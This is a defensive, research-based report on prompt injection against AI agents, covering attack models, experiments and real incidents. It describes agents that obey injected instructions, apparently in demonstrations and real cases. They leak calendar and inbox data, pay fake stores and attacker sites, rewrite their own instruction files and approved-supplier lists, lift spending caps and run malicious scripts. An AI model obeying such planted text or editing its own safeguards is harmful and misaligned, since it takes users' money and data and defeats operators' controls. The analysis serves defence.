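Nobody who connected a calendar to Gemini CLI would have thought of it as giving strangers access to the calendar. The same goes for permission to open images or send email. The danger comes from having all of them in one agent. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the combination that makes theft possible:

- access to private data
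- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate outward that could carry the data

To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that can access private data, reads untrusted content containing the attacker's instructions, and can send data out. In the Trail of Bits demonstration, the private data was in Google Calendar, the untrusted content was an uploaded image, and the agent sent the data out by email.

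A single tool can combine access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Willison's example is the official GitHub MCP server, which connects agents to the software-hosting site GitHub. The server could read private repositories as well as public issues, which anyone can file, and it could create pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that exposed the private data. Email comes close, since an inbox is private, strangers can write to it, and many email tools can also send.

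Willison lists 14 AI products and features where this kind of theft was possible between April 2023 and February 2025, among them ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The companies fixed almost all of the problems promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out, which left the model as susceptible as before. This works when one company controls the whole product. It doesn't help a user who connects one company's email tool to another's document tool, which MCP makes easy, because neither company knows what the other's tool can do. New attacks on agents still appear regularly. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

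The trifecta describes data theft, but some attackers want to delete a file or make a payment instead. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which draws on Willison's idea, covers these cases by widening "communicate outward" to include changing state, which means altering anything outside the conversation. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these within one session: untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

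Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical Email-Bot that manages a user's inbox. A spam message contains an instruction to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. If Email-Bot processes only messages from trusted senders, the instruction never reaches the model. If the bot runs in a test environment with no real data, the model may follow the instruction but has no private data to send. If it can send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, the attack fails at the sending step. Each restriction makes the bot less useful; a sales department, for example, would get limited use from an email assistant that ignores strangers.

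The rule applies to a whole session because earlier instructions can remain in the model's input. An agent that browses the web in the morning and opens the payroll file in the afternoon of the same session has combined the two, even if it never used both tools at once. Meta does allow an agent to search the internet and later open internal systems, provided that it first loses its ability to communicate for the rest of the session.

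Whether a system stays within the rule's limit of two also depends on what its operator considers sensitive. The expense assistant reads receipts from strangers and creates records, so it has untrustworthy inputs and can change state. If the company decides that the expense system isn't sensitive, the assistant satisfies the rule but can still fill the accounts with false entries. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the practice of giving a system only the permissions its current task needs.

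Combining permissions can also create risks when no private documents are involved. OpenAI gives the example of a shell, a tool that runs commands on a computer, combined with unrestricted internet access. An operator might block an agent's email tool and limit spending through its payment tool, but an agent with both a shell and open internet access may be able to bypass those restrictions. OpenAI therefore recommends testing tools in combination as well as individually, and repeating the review when a tool changes.

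## How can an injection change the rules first and act later?

Meta's Rule of Two assumes that an agent's permissions stay as the operator set them, but some agents can change their own. Suppose the expense assistant can now pay suppliers. The harness lets it pay anyone on a list of approved suppliers and asks the employee to approve payments to anyone else. The assistant can edit the list, because employees like to add suppliers by asking it. An instruction injected through an invoice then makes the assistant add a name to the list. No money moves until two weeks later, when an invoice arrives under that name. The harness finds the name on the list, and the assistant pays without asking anyone.

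A two-phase injection first changes the agent's standing rules, which are the instructions, saved memories and permission settings that govern it across steps or sessions. The agent then uses its tools under the changed rules.

### Why the later check passes

Let R be the rules in force, and let *a* be an action that R forbids, such as paying the new supplier without asking.

- Phase one: the agent makes a change *w*, which replaces R with R′.
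- Phase two: R′ permits *a*, and the agent does it.

A permission check determines whether the current rules permit an action. By phase two, the injection has changed the rules from R to R′, so a correctly working check allows the action. The payment log shows an approved supplier. A more careful check at this point would help only if the harness kept a copy of R that the agent could not edit and compared it with R′.

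The attack therefore works only if R permits *w*, meaning that the original rules let the agent amend them because of something a stranger wrote. The amendment also tends to look less alarming than the action it prepares for, so someone who would never approve the payment might well approve a one-line edit to a list.

The delay makes the cause harder to find. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) points out that a document can leave behind a memory that steers an action weeks later, when the document is gone. Delay also weakens any limit that applies to a single session, such as the Rule of Two. An agent might read strangers' emails in one session, with no access to private data, and open the payroll files in another, with no outside content. Both sessions satisfy the rule. But if the agent saved a memory while reading the emails and loads it alongside the payroll files, a stranger's text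 has reached the private data. The operator can avoid this by counting the memory as an untrustworthy input.

### Where an agent's rules are kept

An agent's rules can be in the conversation, in text that the harness saves and loads later, or in settings that the software enforces. An action needs the agreement of both the model and the harness:

*a* happens = (the model proposes *a*, given the conversation and the saved text) AND (the harness permits *a*, given the settings)

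| Where the rule is | Example | How long a change lasts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A claim in the chat that the employee has approved a supplier | Until the conversation ends | What the model is willing to do |
| Saved text | A memory or instruction file | Until someone edits or deletes it | What the model is willing to do |
| Enforced settings | The list of suppliers that the harness pays without asking | Until someone resets it | What the harness allows |

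MITRE's *Thread*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, warns that a chat may continue over several sessions. In a shared channel, one person's message can also affect how the agent later treats everyone else. Agents can be too ready to believe claims about who is talking to them. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) describes six months of tests by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Agents regularly complied when the testers posed as administrators or as people debugging the system.

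If an injection changes text that an agent saves, the change can affect later conversations. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, keeps much of its guidance in text files. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) divides OpenClaw's files into those that hold the agent's capabilities, those that hold its identity and operating rules, and those that hold its knowledge of its owner. In February, MITRE (2026) reported that OpenClaw stored web pages, its owner's commands and the output of third-party add-ons in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. The agent could therefore retrieve a stranger's text later with nothing to distinguish it from the owner's.

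Companies have already tried to write to assistants' memories for marketing. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports 50 examples from 31 companies, found over 60 days among links in email traffic. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The links typically sat behind a button offering an AI summary of a page. Clicking it opened the reader's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company favourably.

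Microsoft's count includes attempts whether or not they succeeded. It says that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. A slanted recommendation is also less serious than a fraudulent payment. But a click one month could affect what the assistant recommends the next, and Microsoft doubts that users would notice or know how to check.

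Only a change to the enforced settings alters what the harness allows. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* includes attacks that switch off a requirement for human oversight. Such a change can outlast the agent that made it and affect every agent that shares the configuration. (MITRE also includes changes to the system prompt, which is saved text rather than an enforced setting.)

An enforced setting is only as reliable as its protection against edits. The supplier list was enforced, but the assistant could edit it. Developers increasingly design harnesses so that users can replace parts of them, and NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* (August 2026) argues that such a layer can't reliably guard against its own modification. It therefore treats the harness as guidance for the agent and gives final authority to the environment in which the agent runs.

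The distinction between what a model will do and what it is permitted to do matters less when an operator has written a rule only as text. If a sentence in an instruction file is all that prevents a payment, an attacker can remove that protection by changing the sentence. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, also complicate the distinction because they can contain code that runs directly on the owner's computer without the model inspecting it. An altered skill can therefore do damage without any decision by the model.

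### The promptware kill chain

Security analysts call the sequence of stages in an attack a kill chain. In January 2026 Brodt and colleagues proposed one for "promptware", their name for prompts that work like malware by exploiting an application's language model. It has seven stages:

1. **Initial access:** the injected instruction enters the model's input.
2. **Privilege escalation:** a jailbreak gets the model to do something that it would otherwise refuse.
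3. **Reconnaissance:** the injected prompt has the model find out which files, tools and other agents it can reach.
4. **Persistence:** the instruction survives beyond a single use of the model.
5. **Command and control:** the application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or devices.
7. **Actions on objective:** the attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data or a payment.

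Attackers can skip, combine or reorder these stages. In a two-phase injection, phase one normally includes initial access and persistence, as well as privilege escalation if the model would otherwise refuse to change the rules. Phase two includes the action on the objective, sometimes after command and control or lateral movement. Reconnaissance could come in either phase, but an attacker who has prepared for a particular product doesn't need it.

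Brodt and colleagues define privilege mainly as the model's willingness to use abilities it was trained or instructed to withhold. This definition fits a change to the conversation or to saved text better than a change to an enforced setting. Yet they also list getting past an approval requirement as a case of privilege escalation.

Their idea of persistence also covers more than a change of rules. In what they call retrieval-dependent persistence, the instruction stays in an email or document and has an effect only when the application retrieves that item again, so the agent's rules don't change. Retrieval-independent persistence is much closer to phase one, because the instruction is stored in something like ChatGPT's saved memories and can influence every later conversation, whatever the user asks about.

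An attacker often doesn't need to change the rules first. Brodt and colleagues note that initial access alone may be enough if the instruction asks for something the model would ordinarily do. In Trail of Bits' demonstration, the attack stole calendar data without changing any rules, because the default configuration had already turned off confirmations. Even perfect protection of the rules would not prevent harmful actions that the rules already permit.

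### What the 36 cases show

Brodt and colleagues also examined 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which stages each one reached. In the abstract, they count "at least twenty-one" attacks with four or more stages, but in the introduction they count at least fifteen. Their case-by-case data show 22, of which 13 reached four stages, nine reached five, and none went further. The introduction's figure matches the count for 2025 and 2026 alone.

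None of the three cases from 2023 had four stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and 2026. This is good evidence that longer attacks have become possible, but weaker evidence of how common they are, because the researchers selected prominent cases, many of which were demonstrations by other researchers.

The total also depends on the broad definition of persistence. The paper records persistence in 17 cases, but in nine of them the instruction merely waited in something that the application might retrieve. If those nine did not count as persistent, the number of attacks with four or more stages would fall from 22 to 17. Only six cases have the retrieval-independent kind. (Of the other two, one persisted in a code repository and one lasted for a session.)

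One of those six, from October 2024, saved instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly fetch new commands from pages the attacker controlled. This let the attacker decide what to do with the assistant after the injection had succeeded. Three of the six involved flaws in coding assistants. The flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, public since August 2025, does not affect Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12 or later, according to GCVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025).

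### Changing OpenClaw's instructions

In September 2026, Chen, Tsai and colleagues measured how often phase one of an injection succeeded. They simulated an OpenClaw agent connected to a Discord chat channel. The attacker was an ordinary member of the channel with no authority over the agent. The agent's instructions told it not to follow commands in outside content, and the software marked the attacker's messages as untrusted.

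The researchers chose 100 tool calls as targets. Each would overwrite one of the files that OpenClaw loads into its system prompt every time it starts, adding a sentence that permitted something previously forbidden. An attempt counted as a success only if the model made exactly the specified call and wrote nothing else that might alert a person in the channel.

With text alone, the attack succeeded for none of the targets on GPT-5.5 and for 32% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With text and an image, it succeeded for 90% on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A successful attack moved the attacker's words from the least trusted part of the model's input to the most trusted, where they would stay until someone noticed and removed them.

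The image clearly made a large difference, but the comparison is limited because the researchers used different text in the two conditions and report no test with an image alone. They could also revise each attack many times against the model, so the figures apply to a persistent attacker rather than someone who posts a single picture. The simulation measured only whether the agent changed its rules, not what it would do afterwards.

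The researchers then sent one of the resulting images, with a text message, to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent overwrote its saved instructions, and after a follow-up message it downloaded and ran a malicious script. This single success shows that the full sequence can work, but it doesn't give a success rate. The agent already had the tools to run the script, and the change to its saved instructions removed the caution that had prevented it from doing so.

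An attacker can achieve the same result without an image. In a February 2026 demonstration described by MITRE, the security company HiddenLayer used a malicious web page to plant lasting instructions in OpenClaw's future system prompts. MITRE lists changes to an agent's configuration among the techniques common across its OpenClaw investigations.

### Protecting the rules from the agent

A defence against two-phase injection has to apply when the agent tries to make the change *w*, and it must prevent any step influenced by untrusted content from writing to the rules. If the harness enforces this, the invoice cannot cause the agent to add a supplier to the list, and the later permission check uses the rules that the operator intended.

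Influence is hard to trace because a tool call doesn't show which words in the model's input led to it. After the model reads outside content, a cautious harness can treat everything it writes for the rest of the session as influenced by that content. But this also blocks many harmless changes.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) avoids the tracing problem with a stricter rule. An agent should never be able to modify its own configuration or instruction files, wherever they are, even with the user's approval. Only the user should change them, by editing them directly. NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce this because a harness that inspects tool calls may be unable to track what happens once a command starts another program.

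Some actions may need to be blocked even if the user approves them, because people who see many approval requests can get into the habit of accepting them without reading. For risky actions that do allow approval, NVIDIA recommends asking every time and never storing the answer. Otherwise, a user's approval of a legitimate edit to a sensitive file could also allow an attacker's later edit to the same file.

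The red team's tests, reported in July 2026, support this advice. The team could sometimes alter an agent's memory and instruction files just by telling the agent to edit them. It also found that attackers routinely got past defences that relied on a prompt or a second model's judgement. NVIDIA therefore recommends that an agent's environment not be able to reconfigure itself.

Even completely banning an agent from editing its instruction files doesn't stop other programs from changing them. In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (April 2026), NVIDIA's red team describes a test in which a malicious software library rewrote the file of project instructions that OpenAI's Codex reads. OpenAI planned no changes, reasoning that an attacker who can already run code through a library gains little more by rewriting the file. NVIDIA called that a fair assessment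 but still recommends limiting which files agents can write to, using security software to protect instruction files from tampering, and setting alerts for unexpected changes.

### Agents that have to learn

A ban on edits suits permission settings and instruction files, which people seldom need to change. It doesn't suit memories, because an assistant is much less useful if it can't remember how its user likes reports written or that a supplier has moved to a new bank. Some of what it needs to learn also comes from outsiders, since the supplier usually sends the new bank details.

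The agent can ask the user to confirm each new memory, but Brodt and colleagues note that people make mistakes when confirming. Regularly wiping the memory limits how long an attack lasts, but it also erases everything useful the agent has learned.

A more promising approach lets outside content into memory without giving it authority. The system must then keep track of where each memory came from, but summaries can hide the source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that condense what they have read into short notes. If a web page recommends a workflow, for example, the agent might record it as the user's own habit. In one set of tests, at least 96% of the notes misrepresented outside content in a similar way. Filters that look for suspicious wording often failed because the summaries had removed that wording.

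Xu and colleagues propose that summarising should never increase authority:

authority of a claim in memory ≤ lowest authority of any source supporting it

The platform records a memory's sources separately from its text, so writing "user-confirmed" in a note does not give it more authority. The agent can use outside information for reading and research, but it needs the user's recorded confirmation before it spends money, changes credentials or causes other external effects. A confirmation raises a claim's authority only for the specific target and kind of action the user confirmed.

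In the tests, this check blocked every unauthorised high-risk action and still allowed actions that the user had confirmed. The result depends on the platform recording sources, confirmations and risks correctly, which the researchers assumed in their main tests. Under that assumption, the design almost guarantees a perfect score.

Motwani tested whether a model needs such enforcement or reliably acts on labels without it. Six models each worked as a back-office assistant through 60 simulated sessions. Outside documents contained 150 planted items per model, such as false payment details, and later requests gave the model a chance to use them. The table shows how often a planted item led to a wrong action.

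| Model | No defence | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were almost enough for four of the six models, but an operator relying on them would have to know which four. When a model could see both a trusted and an untrusted memory and used one of them, all six preferred the trusted one. They failed when only untrusted information was available, or when the system had merged the user's information with an outsider's. Enforcement removed most of the difference between models. The remaining 5% for Llama came entirely from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. When that user approved half of the bad requests, the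 figure rose to 15%.

Without a defence, the models differed mostly in what they saved. Llama saved something from every planted document. The other five models usually ignored planted items worded as blunt commands, but some saved most of the items that read like ordinary updates. A keyword filter on new memories did not change the results.

Even with no attacker, enforcement reduced the share of requests each model got right without asking the user anything to 86%, which was 3 to 14 percentage points lower than with no defence. Each legitimate fact from outside required one exchange with the user, after which the system treated it as the user's own. That seems reasonable for an agent that makes payments, but perhaps not for one that only drafts emails. Showing labels without enforcing them lowered some models' results more, by up to 30 points. In that version, merged memories took on the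 lower trust level and expired, so the agent had to ask again for things the user had already told it.

These results probably understate the danger, because Motwani's planted items were simple and not adapted to the defence. A real user may also be less attentive than the simulated one, especially after weeks of routine requests.

Both studies also assume that the system can recognise what comes from the user. The summary buttons that Microsoft found exploit this assumption, since the company's request arrives in the user's own message box after a genuine click. An uploaded photograph poses a similar problem because it is part of the user's message but may contain a stranger's words. A system that labels memories by source would therefore have to trust the employee's typed request but not the receipt attached to it.

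## Which actions cannot be undone, and has real harm occurred?

Xu and colleagues propose requiring a user's confirmation before an agent spends money or changes credentials. One reason to do so is that these actions are hard to undo. A user can delete a bad draft, but once the agent has emailed it to a customer, deleting the user's copy doesn't remove the customer's.

### What it takes to undo an action

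| Action | What reversal requires | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Nothing, if the contents go no further | The contents stay in the model's input, where a later step can leak them |
| Editing a record with version history | Restoring the earlier version | Decisions that people based on the wrong version |
| Deleting without a backup | Rebuilding the data from other sources | Gaps that no other source can fill |
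| Sending a message | A correction, and a recipient who accepts it | Whatever the recipient learned, did or forwarded |
| Disclosing a secret | Replacing the secret, if it is replaceable | Copies, and anything the attacker has already done with it |
| Paying | Help from the recipient, a bank or a court | Money that nobody recovers |
| Operating a physical device | Operating it again | Whatever happened in the meantime |

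The operator can restore an edited record without anyone's help. A message, a secret or a payment goes to someone else, so undoing the action depends partly on what that person does.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) use a similar scale in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, a study of attacks on Google's Gemini assistants. They rate operational damage by the effort needed to reverse it, from "minor" for something the user can easily put right to "critical" for a lost capability, such as control of an account. They rate financial, safety and privacy damage separately, and an attack's overall impact is the highest of the four ratings. They rate opening someone's window by remote control as minor operational damage, because the owner can close it again, but as severe safety damage, because a burglar could climb in, and critical privacy damage, because someone could photograph the people inside.

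Closing the window restores the system's state, but it doesn't reverse the effects on people. Correcting a record may also leave earlier effects in place. If a receipt makes the expense assistant file a lunch under the wrong category, an accountant can quickly correct the entry. If the company has already used that entry in a tax return, it must also correct the return. Nassi and colleagues rate deleting a calendar event as minor because the user can reschedule the meeting, which is reasonable only if the user notices in time.

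Disclosing a secret is the clearest example of an action that can't be fully undone. Changing a stolen password stops the attacker from using it again, but it doesn't retrieve emails the attacker has already copied, and it may not close any other way in the attacker has set up. Other secrets, such as a diagnosis or the terms of a merger, can't be replaced.

Replacing a secret can also go wrong. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company, which makes a coding assistant, learned that outsiders could have obtained the tokens it used to publish software. It began replacing them on 9 February 2026, but in one case it deleted the wrong token. The management page it used as a check showed no active tokens because the exposed one wasn't listed there. Eight days later, someone used the exposed token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program.

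### Delay, repetition and an invented example

Many actions cost more the longer they go unnoticed. Nassi and colleagues assign a small financial cost to switching on a boiler, because a user who is away may not find out for hours or days. Repeating an attack also takes little effort, since the attacker can send the same calendar invitation to another person.

If an attack continues at a steady rate, a rough estimate of the loss is:

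loss = unauthorised actions per day × days until someone stops them × unrecovered cost of each action

All the figures in the following example are invented. Over 50 days, a company's agents carry out 50,000 tasks in which they read an injected instruction, and the injection succeeds 0.1% of the time:

50,000 × 0.001 = 50 unauthorised actions

The table compares the loss when each of those actions is a draft, a sent email or a payment.

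| Action | Invented cost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | $2 for a reviewer to spot and delete each one | $100 |
| Sent email | $50 to correct each one, plus $10,000 for each of the five that contain confidential data | $52,500 |
| Payment | $1,000 each, of which the company recovers 40% | $30,000 |

The model is equally easy to deceive in all three cases, but the expected loss from payments is 300 times the expected loss from drafts. The order of the last two rows depends entirely on the invented costs, and larger payments would reverse it. The expected loss from drafts stays low under most assumptions, as long as reviewers catch the bad ones. If they approve one bad draft in ten, five emails go out and the expected loss rises to about $5,350.

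But reviewing all 50,000 drafts at $2 each would cost $100,000, more than the expected loss from either the emails or the payments. If employees would read the drafts anyway, the protection adds almost no cost. Otherwise, the company might do better to require approval only for large payments and for emails with confidential attachments. It might also accept a higher average cost to rule out a single loss that it couldn't survive.

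At one unauthorised payment a day, stopping the attack after five days would limit the loss to $3,000. Early detection helps less with secrets. If all five confidential emails contain the same customer list, the first does most of the damage. It could also come early: with 1,000 exposed tasks a day, the chance of at least one unauthorised action on the first day is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. (This treats the tasks as independent. In practice, an injection that works on one agent will probably work on others that run the same model, so successes would tend to come in clusters.)

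### Demonstrations on live products

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated their attacks on Gemini's web and mobile apps and on Google Assistant, using only their own accounts and homes. In the best-known attacks, the attacker put an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the title entered the model's input along with the real appointments. Once the user sent another ordinary reply, such as "thanks", Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. In another demonstration, it opened Zoom on the user's phone and streamed video to the attacker.

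The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. The likelihood part of that rating covers the skill, equipment, knowledge and time an attack needs, and how much the user has to do. It doesn't measure how often such attacks have occurred, so the 73% is evidence of exposure rather than of harm.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded with more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter link handling, and classifiers that look for injected prompts. The researchers estimated that mitigations could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the attacks had opened real windows. No one outside the research is known to have been harmed. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect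 prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. The security group Aim Labs discovered that an outsider's email could make Copilot gather confidential data and include it in a request for an image. The image loaded automatically, so the data left without the victim clicking on anything. The attack evaded Microsoft's filter for injected prompts and its removal of suspicious links. Another rule blocked requests to unknown websites, so the attack sent its request through a Microsoft Teams address that the rule allowed.

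Researchers found and disclosed EchoLeak. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores measure how much an attacker could do with a flaw, not whether anyone has used it. Microsoft fixed the service and said it knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw.

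The absence of known victims is less reassuring because data theft is harder to notice than a stolen payment, which appears on a statement. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Visually hidden text in an email made the agent find private data in the inbox and send it to the attacker. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. Because the agent ran on the provider's servers, the outgoing request might not appear in the records of the user's browser or the employer's security software.

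An agent can also lose its user's money without reading any injected instruction. Hackread's *AI Browsers Can Be Tricked Into Paying Fake Stores in PromptFix Attack* reports a test in which the security company Guardio built an imitation of Walmart's online shop. When asked to buy an item there, Perplexity's AI browser Comet entered the saved payment details and completed the purchase without asking permission. A defence that only looked for injected commands would have missed this, because the agent was following its user's request.

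### Attempts on the open web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion web pages. Google searched for known patterns, used Gemini to classify the matches and had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business and requests for AI systems to stay away. A small number were designed to steal data, and some would have deleted the files on a user's computer if an agent had obeyed them.

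Google found little sophistication in these injections and considered the file-deleting instructions unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without the underlying counts, this doesn't show how common such pages are. The archive also omits most social media, and a search for known patterns misses unfamiliar ones.

The security company Zscaler found web pages built to make AI agents pay money. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (mid-2026) describes a site posing as documentation for a piece of programming software. Off-screen text and data meant for search engines presented a $3 payment, by card or cryptocurrency, as a routine step in fixing an error. The site also tried to cheat human developers this way. Zscaler linked it to ten code repositories, each leading to a similar site.

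Zscaler tested the trick by building an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and running it on 26 models. The agent paid when running on four of them: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sites were real, but the agent was Zscaler's own and no real money was at risk, so Zscaler goes too far in describing its results as showing "measurable real-world impact".

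There is little evidence of victims. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that none matched the small amount the site requested. Card payments wouldn't appear in that wallet, so an agent may have paid by card without Zscaler knowing. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's report doesn't establish that, and anyone who counted incidents from such summaries would record a loss where the evidence shows only an attempt.

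Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that he suspected the attackers chose amounts of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. An attacker who takes so little from each victim needs many victims, and a public web page can reach them. A cap on each payment does little to stop such small thefts, but a cap on total spending would help. The agent must not be able to change either cap. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of the ten frontier models tested by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale bypassed the user's policies to lift spending caps.

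Established companies also inject prompts. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud admitted that its official command-line tool had returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), these included requests for the user's login name, the computer's public internet address and the agent's operating instructions. The company described the messages as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop returning them as prompts.

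The developer who found the messages had asked the service ordinary questions about his account, and none of the requested details were needed to answer them. His agent sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent complied, but Alibaba Cloud has not disclosed whether it received any data. The developer's checks indicated that the messages came from Alibaba's servers, so a rule that trusted content from a verified supplier would have let them through.

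### Confirmed losses

On 4 May 2026, an attacker took cryptocurrency worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, the AI chatbot on X. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from posts and the public record of the transfer. The wallet came from Bankr, a service that creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. Bankr's bot makes transfers in response to plain-language posts. The attacker reportedly posted a message in Morse code, and Grok's public reply translated it into an instruction for the bot, which then sent the attacker 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB.

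The original post was later deleted, so its exact contents are uncertain, but the transfer is on record. Grok only translated a message, which is normally harmless, but Bankr's bot treated the translation as an order from the wallet's owner. An earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but Bankr's developer said that a rewrite had left out that protection.

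The attack also seems to have had two phases. In the first, the wallet reportedly received a membership token that widened its permission to make transfers. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* both report that the token was a gift, and the database attributes it to the attacker. If the attacker did send the token, this phase needed no prompt injection.

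Bankr's developer reported that 80% of the funds came back. The remaining 20% was worth about $31,000 to $40,000 at the original valuation, and the attacker reportedly kept some of it as an informal reward for exposing the flaw. No technical safeguard brought the returned money back. CryptoSlate points out that once a wallet signs and broadcasts a transfer, recovery depends on the other party, public pressure or the police.

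The altered Cline release caused a different kind of harm. In December 2025, Cline set up a Claude-based agent to sort the issues, such as bug reports, filed on its GitHub page. Anyone could file an issue, and the agent could run commands. On 1 January 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan told Cline that an attacker could use an instruction in an issue's title to make the agent run their code, and could then reach Cline's publishing tokens. Cline acted only after Khan published the flaw on 9 February.

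Cline's account explains how an attacker could have used this route. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the actual intrusion to a specific issue whose title contained an injected instruction. The injection exposed the secret. The attacker then used a stolen token to publish the altered program, which was an ordinary software attack.

That version was available for about eight hours, and it installed the OpenClaw agent on users' computers without their consent. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, but the number of machines may be lower, since one computer can download a program more than once. Cline found no malicious code in the release and no theft of user data. The direct harm was therefore modest, largely because of what the intruder chose to publish. The intruder could have used the same token to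 publish a destructive program, and a corrected version would not have restored any files that program deleted.

### The role of images

The instructions behind both losses were text, as were those in Google's search, on Zscaler's payment sites, in Alibaba Cloud's error messages and in the calendar attacks on Gemini. EchoLeak used an image only to carry data out, after an email had delivered the instruction. The evidence that an instruction inside a picture can cause an external action on a live product comes from researchers' demonstrations, such as Trail of Bits' theft of calendar data through Gemini CLI.

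Attackers may have had no need for images while plain text still worked. Some may also have used images without being noticed. Google's search examined the text of web pages, so it could not have found an instruction that existed only in the pixels of an image.

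## How often do attacks succeed in independent tests?

Because there are so few confirmed incidents, almost everything known about how often prompt injection works comes from experiments. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. Published rates range from below 1% to 100%. Much of this variation comes from how each study defines success, because an injection can change the action a model plans and still fail before anything happens outside the conversation.

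Four large studies measure attack success at different points, from a change in what the system intends to do to a completed action. AI companies took part in three of them, though none is a developer's report on its own product. Alibaba employees led one study, which tested an Alibaba model. Meta researchers co-wrote two others, and OpenAI and Anthropic staff contributed to the larger one.

### Changed intent and predicted clicks

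*MMA-SafetyBench* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures attack success at the earliest point, the model's decision to go along with what it sees. The researchers started with trajectories, which are step-by-step records of agents doing harmless tasks. They changed what the agent saw at one step by adding a fake system warning, a permission dialog, a stamp on a receipt or an alert in the last frame of a video. They produced 1,083 altered trajectories: 200 on the web, 209 on desktop computers, 283 on phones, 200 with documents and 191 with video. They tested nine models on the same set and did not adapt the attacks to any particular model.

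Each result received one of three scores. A 5 meant that the output matched the attacker's target, and a 1 meant that the agent ignored or rejected the message and kept to its task. A 3 covered cases in between, where the message disrupted the task but the output didn't match the target. The study reports two rates:

attack success rate = cases scoring 5 ÷ all cases

semantic compromise rate = cases scoring 3 or 5 ÷ all cases

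The semantic compromise rate should count changes of intent that the attack success rate misses. The gap between the two was widest for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on desktop tasks, with an attack success rate of 42.58% and a semantic compromise rate of 78.95%. The highest attack success rate in the study was 87.96%, for GLM-4.6V on video.

| Model | Attack success, desktop | Semantic compromise, desktop | Attack success, lowest to highest of the five settings |
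|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.12% | 93.78% | 44–75% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.58% | 78.95% | 31–58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.68% | 94.74% | 21–74% |
| SEED-1.8 | 54.55% | 86.12% | 55–87% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 14.35% | 40.67% | 14–41% |
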